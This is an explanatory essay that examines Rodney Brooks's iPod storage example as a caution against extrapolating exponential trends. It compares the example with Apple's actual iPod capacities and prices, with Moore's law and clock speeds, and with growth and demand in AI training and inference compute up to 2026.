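# Rodney Brooks's iPod storage example and the extrapolation of AI trends

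## What Brooks argued from the iPod

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the iPod's storage history as a caution about forecasting artificial intelligence. For several years, Apple's music player offered twice as much storage each year for the same price, and then the doubling stopped. Brooks argued that even a regular upward trend is not enough to show that the rise will continue.

Brooks, an Australian, ran MIT's AI Lab for six years from 1997. In 2003 he became the first head of the university's new Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, known as CSAIL, and he held that post until 2007. He co-founded several robotics companies, including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI.

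Brooks (2017) gave the example in an essay on seven habits of thought that, in his view, lead to bad predictions about AI. He posted the essay on his blog on 7 September 2017 as *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. MIT Technology Review ran an edited version on 6 October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

In the blog version, Brooks sorts AI predictions into four kinds, lettered A to D, and tags each bad habit with the letters of the predictions it damages most. He tags exponentials "A,B,B,B,…". B is the Singularity, the idea that an AI will one day do AI research better than people and then, helped by endlessly faster computers, advance beyond what anyone can foresee. So although the passage applies to AI forecasting in general, Brooks was particularly targeting people who predict a date for superhuman AI by extrapolating from faster chips.

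### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period, for instance by doubling every year. If it doubles in a time T, called its doubling time, a starting amount N becomes N × 2^(t/T) after a time t. Ten doublings therefore multiply the amount by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by a little over a million. As *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, such growth looks slow at first and then explosive because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

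Extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a past trend beyond the data, and it is risky with exponentials. A forecaster who has the doubling time exactly right, but expects the doubling to last three periods longer than it does, overestimates the result by a factor of eight.

Moore's law is the most famous exponential in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components that would fit on an integrated circuit, a complete electronic circuit printed on a piece of silicon. In *The End of Moore’s Law*, a blog post from earlier in 2017, Brooks points out that Moore had only four data points: 8 components in 1962, then 16, 32 and 64 in the next three years. Moore predicted that this yearly doubling would continue for ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975, and it did. Later versions of the law tracked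 other quantities, such as transistors, switching speed, memory and disk space. The doubling time stretched to two years or slightly more, but growth continued for about half a century.

Brooks explains why Moore's trend could go on so long. A digital component only has to register whether a voltage is present. He compares it to a pile of sand on a table. If all that matters is whether a pile is there, half the sand works just as well, and so does half of that. Most things don't work this way. Half a milk carton holds half the milk, and Moore himself warned that his trend would not apply to storing energy, since a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms. For a yes-or-no signal, though, the halving can continue until the pile is down to one grain. By 2017, Brooks wrote, chips had reached the single grain and could not halve it again, even though engineers could still have made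 their equipment more precise.

Geometry also helped, because components lie on a flat surface. Fitting twice as many into the same area means shrinking each one to about 71% of its former length and width. Over 25 doublings, the equipment has to become only 5,793 times more precise to fit about 33.5 million times as many components.

The growth depended on investment as well as on the halving. Once the industry believed in Moore's law, companies planned around it. Makers of memory chips knew when customers would expect the next size, and computer designers could work out a couple of years ahead what memory, disks and processors would be on sale. Brooks put the cost of a chip factory at about $7 billion by 2017. Manufacturers moved up in steps of four rather than two so that each generation of factories had time to recover its cost.

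### The iPod figures

Brooks began tracking iPod storage while raising money for CSAIL, which had more than 90 research groups to support. He wanted to show sponsors how fast technology was changing, so he noted how much storage an iPod offered for about $400 each time a new model came out, which by his account was between June and September every year. The table below gives the figures from Brooks's blog version, with the 2017 projection worked out in full.

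| Year | Storage in gigabytes (GB) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 |
| 2004 | 20 |
| 2005 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |
| 2017, if the doubling had continued | 163,840 |
| 2017, largest iPhone | 256 |
| 2017, largest iPod touch | 128 |

Brooks noted with some pride that he had five data points, one more than Moore had. They make four perfect doublings. He joked that Gregor Mendel would have been proud, presumably a reference to the old suspicion that Mendel's results on peas were too neat to be true.

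Ten annual doublings from 2007 to 2017 would turn 160 GB into 163,840 GB, which Brooks rounds to 160,000 GB, or 160 terabytes. The largest iPhone of 2017 had 256 GB and cost more than $400, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 640 even compared with a more expensive device. The largest iPod then on sale had less storage than the 2007 model.

Brooks writes that the growth in iPod storage collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's complete music library. This is demand saturation, the point at which buyers will not pay for more of something because they have enough. Just before this, he gives the more familiar example of Facebook and Twitter, which must eventually run out of new users because there are only so many people alive. The limit for the iPod was how much storage each buyer wanted, and a company could reach that limit while it still had plenty of potential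 customers.

Saturation may not explain the plateau, since storage on music players could also have stopped growing because people switched to playing music on their phones.

### The forecast of 2004

Brooks had made the failed forecast himself thirteen years earlier, in *The Other Exponentials* (2004), a column he wrote for MIT Technology Review while running CSAIL. He argued that Moore's law was only one of many exponentials in information technology and that people should think through where the others led. His first example was storage. A $400 iPod had 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB by early 2004. If this annual doubling continued, Brooks wrote, people would be carrying 20 petabytes in their pockets in 20 years.

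That calculation is also correct. Doubling 20 GB twenty times gives 20 × 1,048,576, or 20,971,520 GB, which is about 21 petabytes. The target year was 2024.

Two data points fix a doubling time only if one already assumes the growth is exponential, and Brooks acknowledged that assumption with his "if". But a few paragraphs later he dropped the condition and expected that a teenager 20 years on would "probably" be able to walk down the street with every film ever made on a $400 iPod. He also named 2017 as the year by which an iPod would hold the complete text of every volume in the Library of Congress. Doubling 20 GB thirteen times gives 163,840 GB, the same as doubling the 2007 model's capacity ten times. The absurd projection in his 2017 essay is therefore the same one his earlier column relied on, for the same year.

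The essay does not mention the column, in which Brooks had extended the iPod trend 20 years. In the blog version, he admits only that he used to extrapolate the figures "a few years out" for sponsors and ask them what everyone would do with all that memory, which is nearly the same question he had asked the magazine's readers. Mentioning the column would have strengthened the example, because the person who misjudged the trend was the head of a leading AI laboratory and had thought about exponentials for a living.

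Brooks's 2004 column also complicates the saturation explanation. In it, he observed that the iPod could already hold the average listener's entire music collection, but argued that collections would grow with more storage and that books and films would follow music. He was right for a while, at least about storage, which kept doubling and by his own figures rose eightfold after the average listener supposedly had enough. By 2017 he had changed the threshold from the average listener's collection to any reasonable person's. That may well be the better threshold, but he identified it after the growth had stopped. In 2004, the belief that listeners already had enough storage would have been a bad reason to predict that the next year's iPod wouldn't have more.

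### From storage to AI

Brooks calls the mistake "exponentialism". He doesn't formally define the word, but he uses it to mean assuming, without good reason, that a process will keep growing exponentially, as chips did. He thinks people in technology came to expect this of everything, including AI, because of fifty years of Moore's law.

His argument against it, laid out step by step, has four premises:

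1. The storage that $400 bought in an iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007.
2. The doubling stopped because buyers had enough.
3. An exponential lasts only while physics permits it and someone gains by paying for it.
4. The success of deep learning, the method behind the recent jump in AI performance, was an isolated event, and no known mechanism guarantees further gains of the same multiple at regular intervals.

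A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential trend in AI therefore needs a reason, beyond the curve itself, to think the growth will continue.

Brooks lists three ways an exponential can fail: it reaches a physical limit, buyers no longer want more, or the process was never exponential in the first place. Moore's law is his example of the first, and the iPod illustrates only the second. He puts AI in the third category, arguing that people have mistaken a burst of progress for a law. He is not predicting that people will tire of better AI as they supposedly tired of iPods with more storage.

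The iPod example shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a trend will continue. Moore's four numbers and Brooks's five both double every year, but Moore's series continued for decades and Brooks's ended at its last data point. Telling them apart in advance would have required knowing how storage and circuits are made and who wanted more of them. This holds even if Brooks is wrong about why the iPod trend stopped. The narrower lesson, that an exponential can end because customers are satisfied, does depend on his explanation.

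Brooks's argument depends most on his premise about deep learning, which he covers in only a few sentences. He says that deep learning was thirty years in the making and that nobody foresaw its success. Other neglected areas of AI research may also produce sudden jumps, but no law governs how often, and nothing in AI corresponds to the repeated halving that drove Moore's law.

Brooks's account of how breakthroughs arrive is persuasive, but it is weaker on what happens afterward. The integrated circuit was also a one-time invention, and decades of regular improvement followed it. Brooks can reply that he knows what made that improvement regular, and that in 2017 he knew of nothing that would do the same for deep learning. But not knowing of a mechanism is weaker evidence than knowing there is none, and a few years of research can overturn it.

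A reader raised a similar point in the comments under the blog post, suggesting that the Space Race might be a better guide than the field's slow past because far more people and money were going into AI than before. Brooks answered that most of the new money was in companies exploiting what deep learning could already do. He thought the boom might even slow the field down by drawing in academics who would otherwise be looking for the next big idea. His answer addresses the hope that money will bring new breakthroughs sooner, but not the possibility that money spent on deep learning would keep improving it year after year.

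Brooks writes that exponentials "can collapse suddenly", but he does not predict that AI will stall, and he expressly allows for more leaps. The first of the essay's seven errors is built on Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thinks both halves apply to AI, and in the magazine version he says that its long-term prospects are "probably being underestimated". Another commenter saw a tension here, because a technology that disappoints early and then outruns everyone's expectations looks a lot like an exponential. But a technology can follow that path without growing exponentially. GPS, Brooks's own example, began as a way to aim bombs and went on to guide farm machinery and synchronize power grids. It surpassed its designers' hopes because people found new uses for it, which no one could have predicted from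 a doubling time.

Brooks does expect AI to progress slowly, and he says so throughout the essay. He writes that human-level general AI is "far, far further away" than many pundits think and that self-driving cars will take decades. But he bases those judgments on things other than his argument about exponentials, such as how narrow the AI systems of 2017 were and how long factories keep old equipment. His argument about exponentials could be right even if all of those judgments were wrong. He was still making that argument in a keynote at an MIT event in May 2024, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reports.

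Claims of this kind are still common. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes a trend of AI capabilities doubling every seven months and extends it to 2030, when AI would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. That is a little over twelve doublings, more than three times as many as the iPod's storage went through. The paper cautions that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Brooks's argument doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but someone persuaded by it would ask what will keep the doubling going until 2030 and who will pay for it.

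## Why iPod storage stopped doubling

Apple's announcements only roughly match Brooks's account, in which the iPod storage available for $400 doubled every year. The end of storage growth is also less clear-cut in the announcements than in his account, because when it stopped depends on what one measures.

### What Apple sold

The first iPod stored songs on a small hard disk, as did the highest-capacity model until Apple withdrew the iPod classic in 2014. The table lists the highest-capacity hard-drive iPod after each change to the line, with its US launch price, and the hard-drive model priced closest to Brooks's $400. Most of the figures come from Apple's announcements, beginning with Apple (2001). The March 2002 price comes from Apple Matters' *March 22, 2002*, the July 2004 prices from *Apple Introduces the New iPod* (2004), the October 2004 price from eWeek's *New iPod Plays Photos*,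 and the September 2006 price from *Apple's new iPod lineup* (Fortt, 2007).

| Date | Largest hard-drive iPod | Launch price | Model closest to $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2001 | 5 GB | $399 | 5 GB ($399) |
| Mar 2002 | 10 GB | $499 | 5 GB ($399) |
| Jul 2002 | 20 GB | $499 | 10 GB ($399) |
| Apr 2003 | 30 GB | $499 | 15 GB ($399) |
| Sep 2003 | 40 GB | $499 | 20 GB ($399) |
| Jul 2004 | 40 GB | $399 | 40 GB ($399) |
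| Oct 2004 | 60 GB | $599 | 40 GB ($399) |
| Feb 2005 | 60 GB | $449 | 30 GB ($349) or 60 GB ($449) |
| Jun 2005 | 60 GB | $399 | 60 GB ($399) |
| Sep 2006 | 80 GB | $349 | 80 GB ($349) |
| Sep 2007 | 160 GB | $349 | 160 GB ($349) |
| Sep 2008 | 120 GB | $249 | 120 GB ($249) |
| Sep 2009 to Sep 2014 | 160 GB | $249 | 160 GB ($249) |

The $399 iPod went from 5 GB of storage in late 2001 to 10 GB in July 2002, 20 GB in September 2003 and 40 GB in July 2004, which is a little faster than doubling every year. The next doubling, to 80 GB, took 26 months, and the one after that took 12. Counting from the day the first iPod went on sale, storage doubled five times in 70 months, or once every 14 months on average. "Doubling every year" is a fair summary of that average, though it doesn't describe most of the individual years well.

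Brooks's table is much smoother than this. It gives 10 GB for 2003, which was the capacity of that year's $299 model. A $399 iPod held 15 GB in Apple's April 2003 range and 20 GB in the September 2003 range. In July 2004 a $399 iPod held 40 GB, but the table gives 20 GB for that year. Brooks's earlier slides, *Technology and Other Trends*, from about March 2008, show less regular growth. They list a 60 GB iPod at $449 in mid-2005 and at $399 in January 2006, and then "finally" 80 GB in September 2006. Next to these figures is the formula 10 GB × 2^(year − 2003). The later table's 40 GB for 2005 matches the formula, but none of the iPods the slides list for mid-2005 held 40 GB.

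The slides still showed iPod storage doubling every year, reaching 40 petabytes in 2025. Six months after that projection, the maximum storage available on an iPod fell.

### Storage per device, per dollar and in total

Whether the growth stopped in 2007 depends on which of three quantities one has in mind.

The capacity of the largest iPod levelled off after reaching 160 GB in September 2007. It fell to 120 GB a year later, returned to 160 GB in 2009 and stayed there for five years.

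Storage per dollar kept improving for a while. A gigabyte in the largest iPod cost about $2.18 in 2007 and $1.56 in 2009. For $249, a buyer could get 30 GB in September 2006, 80 GB in 2007, 120 GB in 2008 and 160 GB in 2009. That is more than a fivefold increase in three years, or a doubling about every 15 months, close to the old pace. The trend lasted two years longer at $249 than at $400.

The storage that $400 bought in an iPod, which was the measure Brooks chose, fell by four-fifths from 2007 to 2008 and then doubled in 2009. After 2007, no hard-drive iPod sold for anywhere near $400. The iPod at that price was the iPod touch, essentially an iPhone without the phone, which used flash memory chips instead of a disk. It held 32 GB for $399 in 2008 and, as TechSpot reported, 64 GB for the same price in 2009.

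Apple's sales totals count iPods of every size together, so they don't measure how much storage was sold. Apple had sold 160 million iPods by September 2008, 220 million a year later, and over 300 million by October 2011, according to MacDailyNews' *Happy 10th Birthday, Apple iPod!* (2011). Sales therefore slowed from about 60 million in the year to September 2009 to roughly 40 million a year afterward. These counts leave out iPhones, so they don't show whether people were carrying less storage in total.

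Even for plain disks, the largest model is a poor guide to how much storage a dollar buys. In *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW*, a 2013 post on DSHR's Blog, David Rosenthal, who works on the economics of long-term storage, compared drive prices at one electronics shop. The largest drive, at 4 terabytes (TB), cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while the 3 TB drive cost 4.3 cents.

### Four possible causes

Brooks attributes the end of the doubling to demand saturation. A trend can also end at a physical or cost limit, when engineers can't provide more or can do so only at a price hardly anyone would accept. It can end through substitution, when people meet the same need with a different product. Or it can end through a product choice, when a manufacturer puts its effort elsewhere even though a bigger version is possible and some customers would buy it.

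There is good evidence that demand for storage was saturated when iPod capacity peaked. Daring Fireball's *Notes and Observations Regarding Yesterday's 'Let's Rock' Apple Special Event* (2008) reports that Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, said at the September 2008 launch that the 80 GB iPod had outsold the 160 GB one. The larger model had cost $100 more, and most buyers evidently didn't think another 80 GB was worth it. A year earlier, Fortt's *iPod sales now driven by style more than storage* (2007) reported that the iPod touch was outselling the 80 GB classic in Apple's online store, although it had a tenth of the storage and cost $50 more. Steve Baker, an analyst at the market researcher NPD, told Fortt that few owners of a 30 GB player needed 160 GB.

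The size of a music library is a less convincing threshold, because Apple had claimed from the start that a whole library would fit. Jobs said in 2001 that the 5 GB iPod let buyers put their "entire music collection" in a pocket, and Apple repeated the phrase for the 10 GB model in its March 2002 announcement. Brooks wrote in his slides that the 10 GB of 2003 was enough for most people's collections, but Apple later sold a 160 GB iPod, with sixteen times that capacity. By Apple's reckoning, 10,000 songs take a month to play back to back, so the 40,000 songs on the 160 GB model would last about four months without a repeat. Most people's collections must have fit long before iPods reached that capacity.

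Disk technology explains the end of the yearly doubling better than Brooks allows. The iPod classic used 1.8-inch disks, usually made by Toshiba. The company's 160 GB drive of September 2007 stored 228 gigabits per square inch, according to *Toshiba's New 160GB 1.8-inch HDD Has Industry Largest Storage Capacity* (2007). To stay on Brooks's curve, the 2008 iPod would have needed 320 GB, but the largest 1.8-inch drive at the time held 240 GB, at 344 gigabits per square inch, according to *Toshiba Unveils New World's Highest Capacity 1.8-inch HDD* (2008). Toshiba reached 320 GB and 516 gigabits per square inch only in November 2009, in a drive meant for PCs, according to *Toshiba Introduces 320GB 1.8-inch HDD* (2009). At that rate, density was doubling about every 22 months, so the yearly doubling of iPod storage would have ended in 2008 even if every customer had wanted more.

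But slower progress in disks can't explain why growth stopped altogether. Toshiba promised to start mass production of the 240 GB drive by the end of September 2008, and The Register's *Toshiba to ship 240GB 1.8in HDD this month* (2008) remarked that this left plenty of time to put it in the new iPods if Apple had wanted to.

Apple seems to have preferred a thinner player. The 160 GB classic of 2007 was 0.3 cm thicker than the 1.1 cm 80 GB version, and The Register (2007) thought the difference looked much larger. Toshiba's 240 GB drive needed two platters, the disks that hold the data, while its 120 GB drive needed one. The 2008 iPod had 120 GB and the slim body. Apple returned to 160 GB the following year, probably without the extra bulk because it could use Toshiba's single-platter 160 GB drive, described on Photography Blog, or something like it. Apple never went higher, and MacRumors'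 *Tim Cook on iPod Classic* recounts that it passed over a 220 GB Toshiba drive in 2011.

The strongest explanation for the long flat stretch after 2009 is that other devices replaced the iPod. Fortune (2022), reporting the end of the last iPod, says that Apple's other devices, especially the iPhone, had gradually eclipsed it. The timing fits, since the iPhone and the iPod touch both came out in 2007. Spotify reached the United States only in 2011, too late for streaming to explain the 2008 cut, but streaming may well have helped keep the classic from recovering.

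The switch also meant moving to much more expensive storage. In the autumn of 2007, an 8 GB touch cost $299 and an 80 GB classic cost $249, so the touch cost about twelve times as much per gigabyte. Some of that paid for the screen and the Wi-Fi, so flash memory was less than twelve times as expensive, but it was still expensive enough that buyers had to accept a large cut in capacity. They could accept it because 8 GB still held about 1,750 songs. People gave up storage for a better device because they had more than they used, so saturation and substitution are hard to separate here. The flash storage in the $299 touch then doubled every year for two years, from 8 GB to 16 GB to 32 GB, while the touch was replacing the hard-drive iPod.

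Both supply and demand played a part in the end of the iPod classic. The Next Web's *iPod Classic was killed because Apple couldn't get the parts* (2014) reports that Tim Cook, Jobs's successor, explained in October 2014 that Apple could no longer get the parts, that designing a replacement would take a massive amount of engineering, that very few people wanted one and that there were reasonable alternatives. Toshiba had dropped its 1.8-inch drives by then. The shortage was probably a late result of weak demand, since manufacturers keep making parts that sell.

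Brooks is right that most buyers had stopped caring about extra space, but that alone doesn't explain why iPod storage stopped doubling. Disk capacity could no longer double every year, Apple favored thinness over capacity, and customers moved to devices whose storage cost far more.

### Photos, video and the iPhone

Apple did look for new things to fill the space. The first 60 GB iPod was the iPod photo of October 2004, which could hold 25,000 pictures, and Apple announced video playback in October 2005. Video uses storage much faster than music does. The 160 GB model could hold enough songs to play for four months, but only 200 hours of video, or a little over eight days. Video files were also growing. Apple advertised 150 hours of video on its 60 GB model in 2005 but only 100 hours on the 80 GB model a year later, so an hour of video grew from 0.4 GB to 0.8 GB.

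This new demand didn't save the hard-drive iPod. Fortt suggested in 2007 that buyers no longer chose players for their capacity partly because Hollywood had put so little video on Apple's store, and that they might want more capacity again if more video became available. NBC's shows returned to the store in September 2008, on the same day that Apple cut the capacity of its largest iPod to 120 GB. A few television deals don't fully test Fortt's idea, but buyers who wanted video also had good reason to prefer the iPod touch's bigger screen.

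People wanted the extra storage on their phones instead. The largest iPhone had 128 GB in 2014, according to TidBITS's *Eulogy for the iPod classic*, and 256 GB by the time Brooks wrote in 2017, already well above the 160 GB that was supposed to satisfy any reasonable music lover. The largest iPhone of 2025 is usually listed at 2 TB. If that is right, the top capacity doubled three times in eight years, or once every 32 months. Yearly doubling would have taken it to about 65 TB. These phones cost far more than $400, so the comparison covers only storage per device.

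People would not pay for much more storage on a music player than their music needed. That limit stopped mattering once they carried phones, which they could also fill with photos and video they took themselves. This kind of saturation can pause a trend for several years without ending it permanently.

### The dispute over clock speed

Processor clock speeds also stopped climbing at about the same time, and people still disagree about why. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose from about 5 million in IBM's 1981 PC to about 2 billion in 2000 and leveled off soon afterward.

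The usual explanation for why clock speeds stopped rising is heat. Switching a circuit more often produces more heat, and past a certain speed the cooling becomes too expensive. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, dates the halt to 2004 and attributes it to physical limits. In *Even more bad news about disks* (2010), on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal reports a different explanation from a talk by James Gosling, the creator of the Java programming language. Gosling argued that there were no strong technological barriers to higher clock speeds, but that faster chips had stopped making money because ordinary customers wanted cheaper ones that used less power.

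The heat and demand explanations overlap. "Too expensive to cool" means too expensive for what customers will pay, and a customer who wants a chip that uses less power is partly asking for less heat. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If heat is the obstacle, clock speed won't rise until someone finds a better way to build or cool a chip, however much people want speed. If demand is the obstacle, clock speed can start rising again as soon as there is a use for it that is worth the money. A graph of clock speed fits both explanations. The iPod is easier to diagnose because there is evidence besides the storage curve, such as the larger drive Apple didn't use and the sales of the 80 GB model.

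Rieber notes that after clock speeds stopped rising, the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially as manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and so did the number of computations a dollar could buy.

Rosenthal applied Gosling's argument to disks, and later events showed how hard it is to tell why a trend has stopped. Dave Anderson of the disk maker Seagate had described a path to 8 TB desktop drives by about 2013. Rosenthal wrote in 2010 that the technology they required, heat-assisted magnetic recording, was "in hand", but that there was no way to make money selling such drives for $100. In his view only demand was missing, because consumers rarely filled their disks anymore and laptops were replacing desktops.

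Three years later, the largest drive in Rosenthal's list of shop prices held 4 TB. By then he was writing about the difficulty of moving to heat-assisted recording and about the floods in Thailand that had wrecked disk factories in October 2011. Rieber reports that disk prices fell exponentially for about thirty years, rose after the floods, and then stayed fairly flat. Weak demand may still have played a part, but the technology was evidently less ready than it had looked in 2010, and nobody could have predicted the floods from past prices.

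## Whether demand for AI computing has been met

Brooks's third premise was that exponential growth lasts only while it is physically possible and someone gains by paying for it. AI computing is a good test of this because operations and chips are much easier to count than ability is to measure.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Inference compute is the computing used to run the trained model to answer questions or do tasks. The record for training compute resembles the capacity of the largest iPod, because each describes a single product. Inference compute is more like the total storage Apple sold, since it depends on how many people use AI and how heavily.

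### The trend line of 2018

The year after Brooks's essay, OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. It found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law.

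The increase in AI computing came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was there, though it warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. It also noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

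At that speed they weren't far away. A 3.4-month doubling multiplies a quantity by about 11.5 each year. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of the time cost single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, growth of 11.5 times a year reaches $1 trillion in five years, or in a little under six if chips become 30% better value every year. By about 2024, a single training run would have used up the whole world's annual hardware budget. Carey (2018) had already asked that July, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, how long experiments could keep growing at such a rate.

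### What happened instead

Training compute kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI put the growth at four to five times a year. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives five times a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a doubling time of 5.2 months. The likely range is four to six times a year. Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over eight years:

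| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 times | 3.4 months | about 300 million times |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | about 1.7 million times |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | about 390,000 times |
| 4.5 times | 5.5 months | about 170,000 times |
| 4 times | 6 months | about 66,000 times |

Extending OpenAI's trend for eight years would have overestimated training compute by a factor of about 1,800 if compute grew 4.5 times a year, or about 800 if it grew 5 times a year. Both errors are larger than the factor of 640 in Brooks's iPod projection. But while iPod storage stopped growing, training compute kept doubling more than twice as fast as iPod storage ever had.

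Actual models give a messier picture. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations. How fast training compute has grown since Brooks's day depends heavily on which earlier model one compares it with:

| Starting model | Released | Training operations | Growth to Grok 4 | Growth per year |
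|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 1 billion times | 5.1 times |
| Google's Neural Machine Translation | 2016 | 7 × 10^21 | 72,000 times | 3.6 times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3,300 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times | 4.3 times |

Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to the date of Grok 4 gives growth of about 160 million times, which is too high by a factor of nearly 50,000. But AlphaGo Zero is an odd starting point because it learned by playing against itself, and most of its computing went into simulating the games. Epoch AI leaves it out of its preferred trend because it makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterward. Growth from AlexNet to Grok 4 averages about five times a year, so OpenAI's 2018 trend was too steep partly because its series ended on AlphaGo Zero.

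There was probably a real slowdown as well. Epoch AI finds that even without the Go programs, growth among the largest models fell to about 4.2 times a year around 2018. One possible reason is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters of chips. Epoch AI's researchers aren't confident of this explanation, and their date for the slowdown depends on how they fit the curve.

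The slower rate has been reasonably accurate. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have taken 10^25 operations to train when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 when Google's Gemini Ultra followed that December. The estimates for those models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. However, this test favors the slower rate, which was chosen with hindsight. With only the data from before GPT-3, a forecaster could have defended any growth rate from threefold to sevenfold a year.

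The most recent period is the hardest to judge because AI companies now disclose little about their training runs, and even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would stand near 5 × 10^27 operations in December 2026, and no publicly known run comes close. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. They have also been using their computing in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of it into experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a big run. The record for a single model, like the record for a single iPod, can therefore stall while the total keeps rising.

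### How much computing is enough

The amount of text a person can read is limited, as is the size of a music library. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text could be generated by the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power. Running a large Chinese model called Kimi K2.6 on short requests, these chips could generate about 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. Reading all that text at 250 words a minute would take more than eleven hours a day. If people used AI only to get answers and read them, the world would already have had enough chips.

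Agents remove that limit because nobody has to read most of the text they handle. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing a program, running it and fixing errors. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this comes to roughly a million tokens of output per employee per day, which would take about 50 hours to read.

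Agents' requests also take much more computing to serve, because the model has to keep so much material in its context. The same Blackwell chips that can produce 20 billion tokens a second on short requests can produce only 500 million on very long ones. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as engineers at Meta or Apple, their demand alone would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

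Research may be the most open-ended use of AI computing, since an experiment often suggests several more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the doubling time has to lengthen soon. The researchers don't pay those prices themselves, so the figure is better evidence of how much they can use than of how much a customer would buy.

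Even open-ended demand has a limit at any given price. A company will stop adding agents once the next one would cost more to run than its work is worth. That limit shifts when prices fall or models improve, whereas the number of songs someone wants to hear changes slowly.

Saturation is more plausible for particular uses. Someone who wants an email tidied up or a recipe scaled for six people may not need the best model, and Epoch AI found that the price of any fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 cost $30. Kimi was about as capable as GPT-5, released the previous August, so anyone who had been satisfied with GPT-5 could now pay far less. These customers resemble the iPod buyers who chose 80 GB over 160 GB. If most users were like them, spending on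 computing could level off while the number of users kept growing.

So far, cheaper AI computing has led to more use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage rising faster than costs fall, so total spending keeps climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. After 2007, by contrast, cheaper storage lowered the price of the hard-drive iPod instead of increasing its capacity.

Good evidence suggests that customers wanted more AI computing in 2026 than they could get. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process had been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. A later estimate in Epoch AI's data has capacity for agents growing 4.6-fold a year, still less than the growth in tokens. Token counts are only a rough guide, though, because they combine tokens from tiny models and huge ones. Rental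 prices are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that an hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, whereas the price would have fallen in a saturated market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also cutting customers' quotas at busy times.

The shortage also affects people who have no interest in AI, because data centers use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and PCs. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. In *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Gangwar (2026) reports IDC's December forecast that phone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the fewest since 2012. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5% in a year. In *The budget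 Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction*, Keverenge (2026) describes IDC's August forecast, which predicted a larger fall in 2026 shipments, of 16.7%.

AI companies are outbidding phone makers for memory, and the cheapest phones are disappearing first. Someone who saw only the shipment figures might wrongly conclude that people had enough phones.

### Customers and investors

High prices for AI computing show that someone is willing to pay, but AI companies can pay with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. Only the customers' money shows what AI is worth to the people using it.

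Customers' spending has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion in December 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, so its customers were paying enough to cover that, though not necessarily its other costs. Some of those customers are presumably start-ups that are themselves funded by investors.

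Revenue is as risky to extrapolate as iPod storage. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's revenue growth had fallen from tenfold a year to sevenfold since July 2025, and suggested that it might already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

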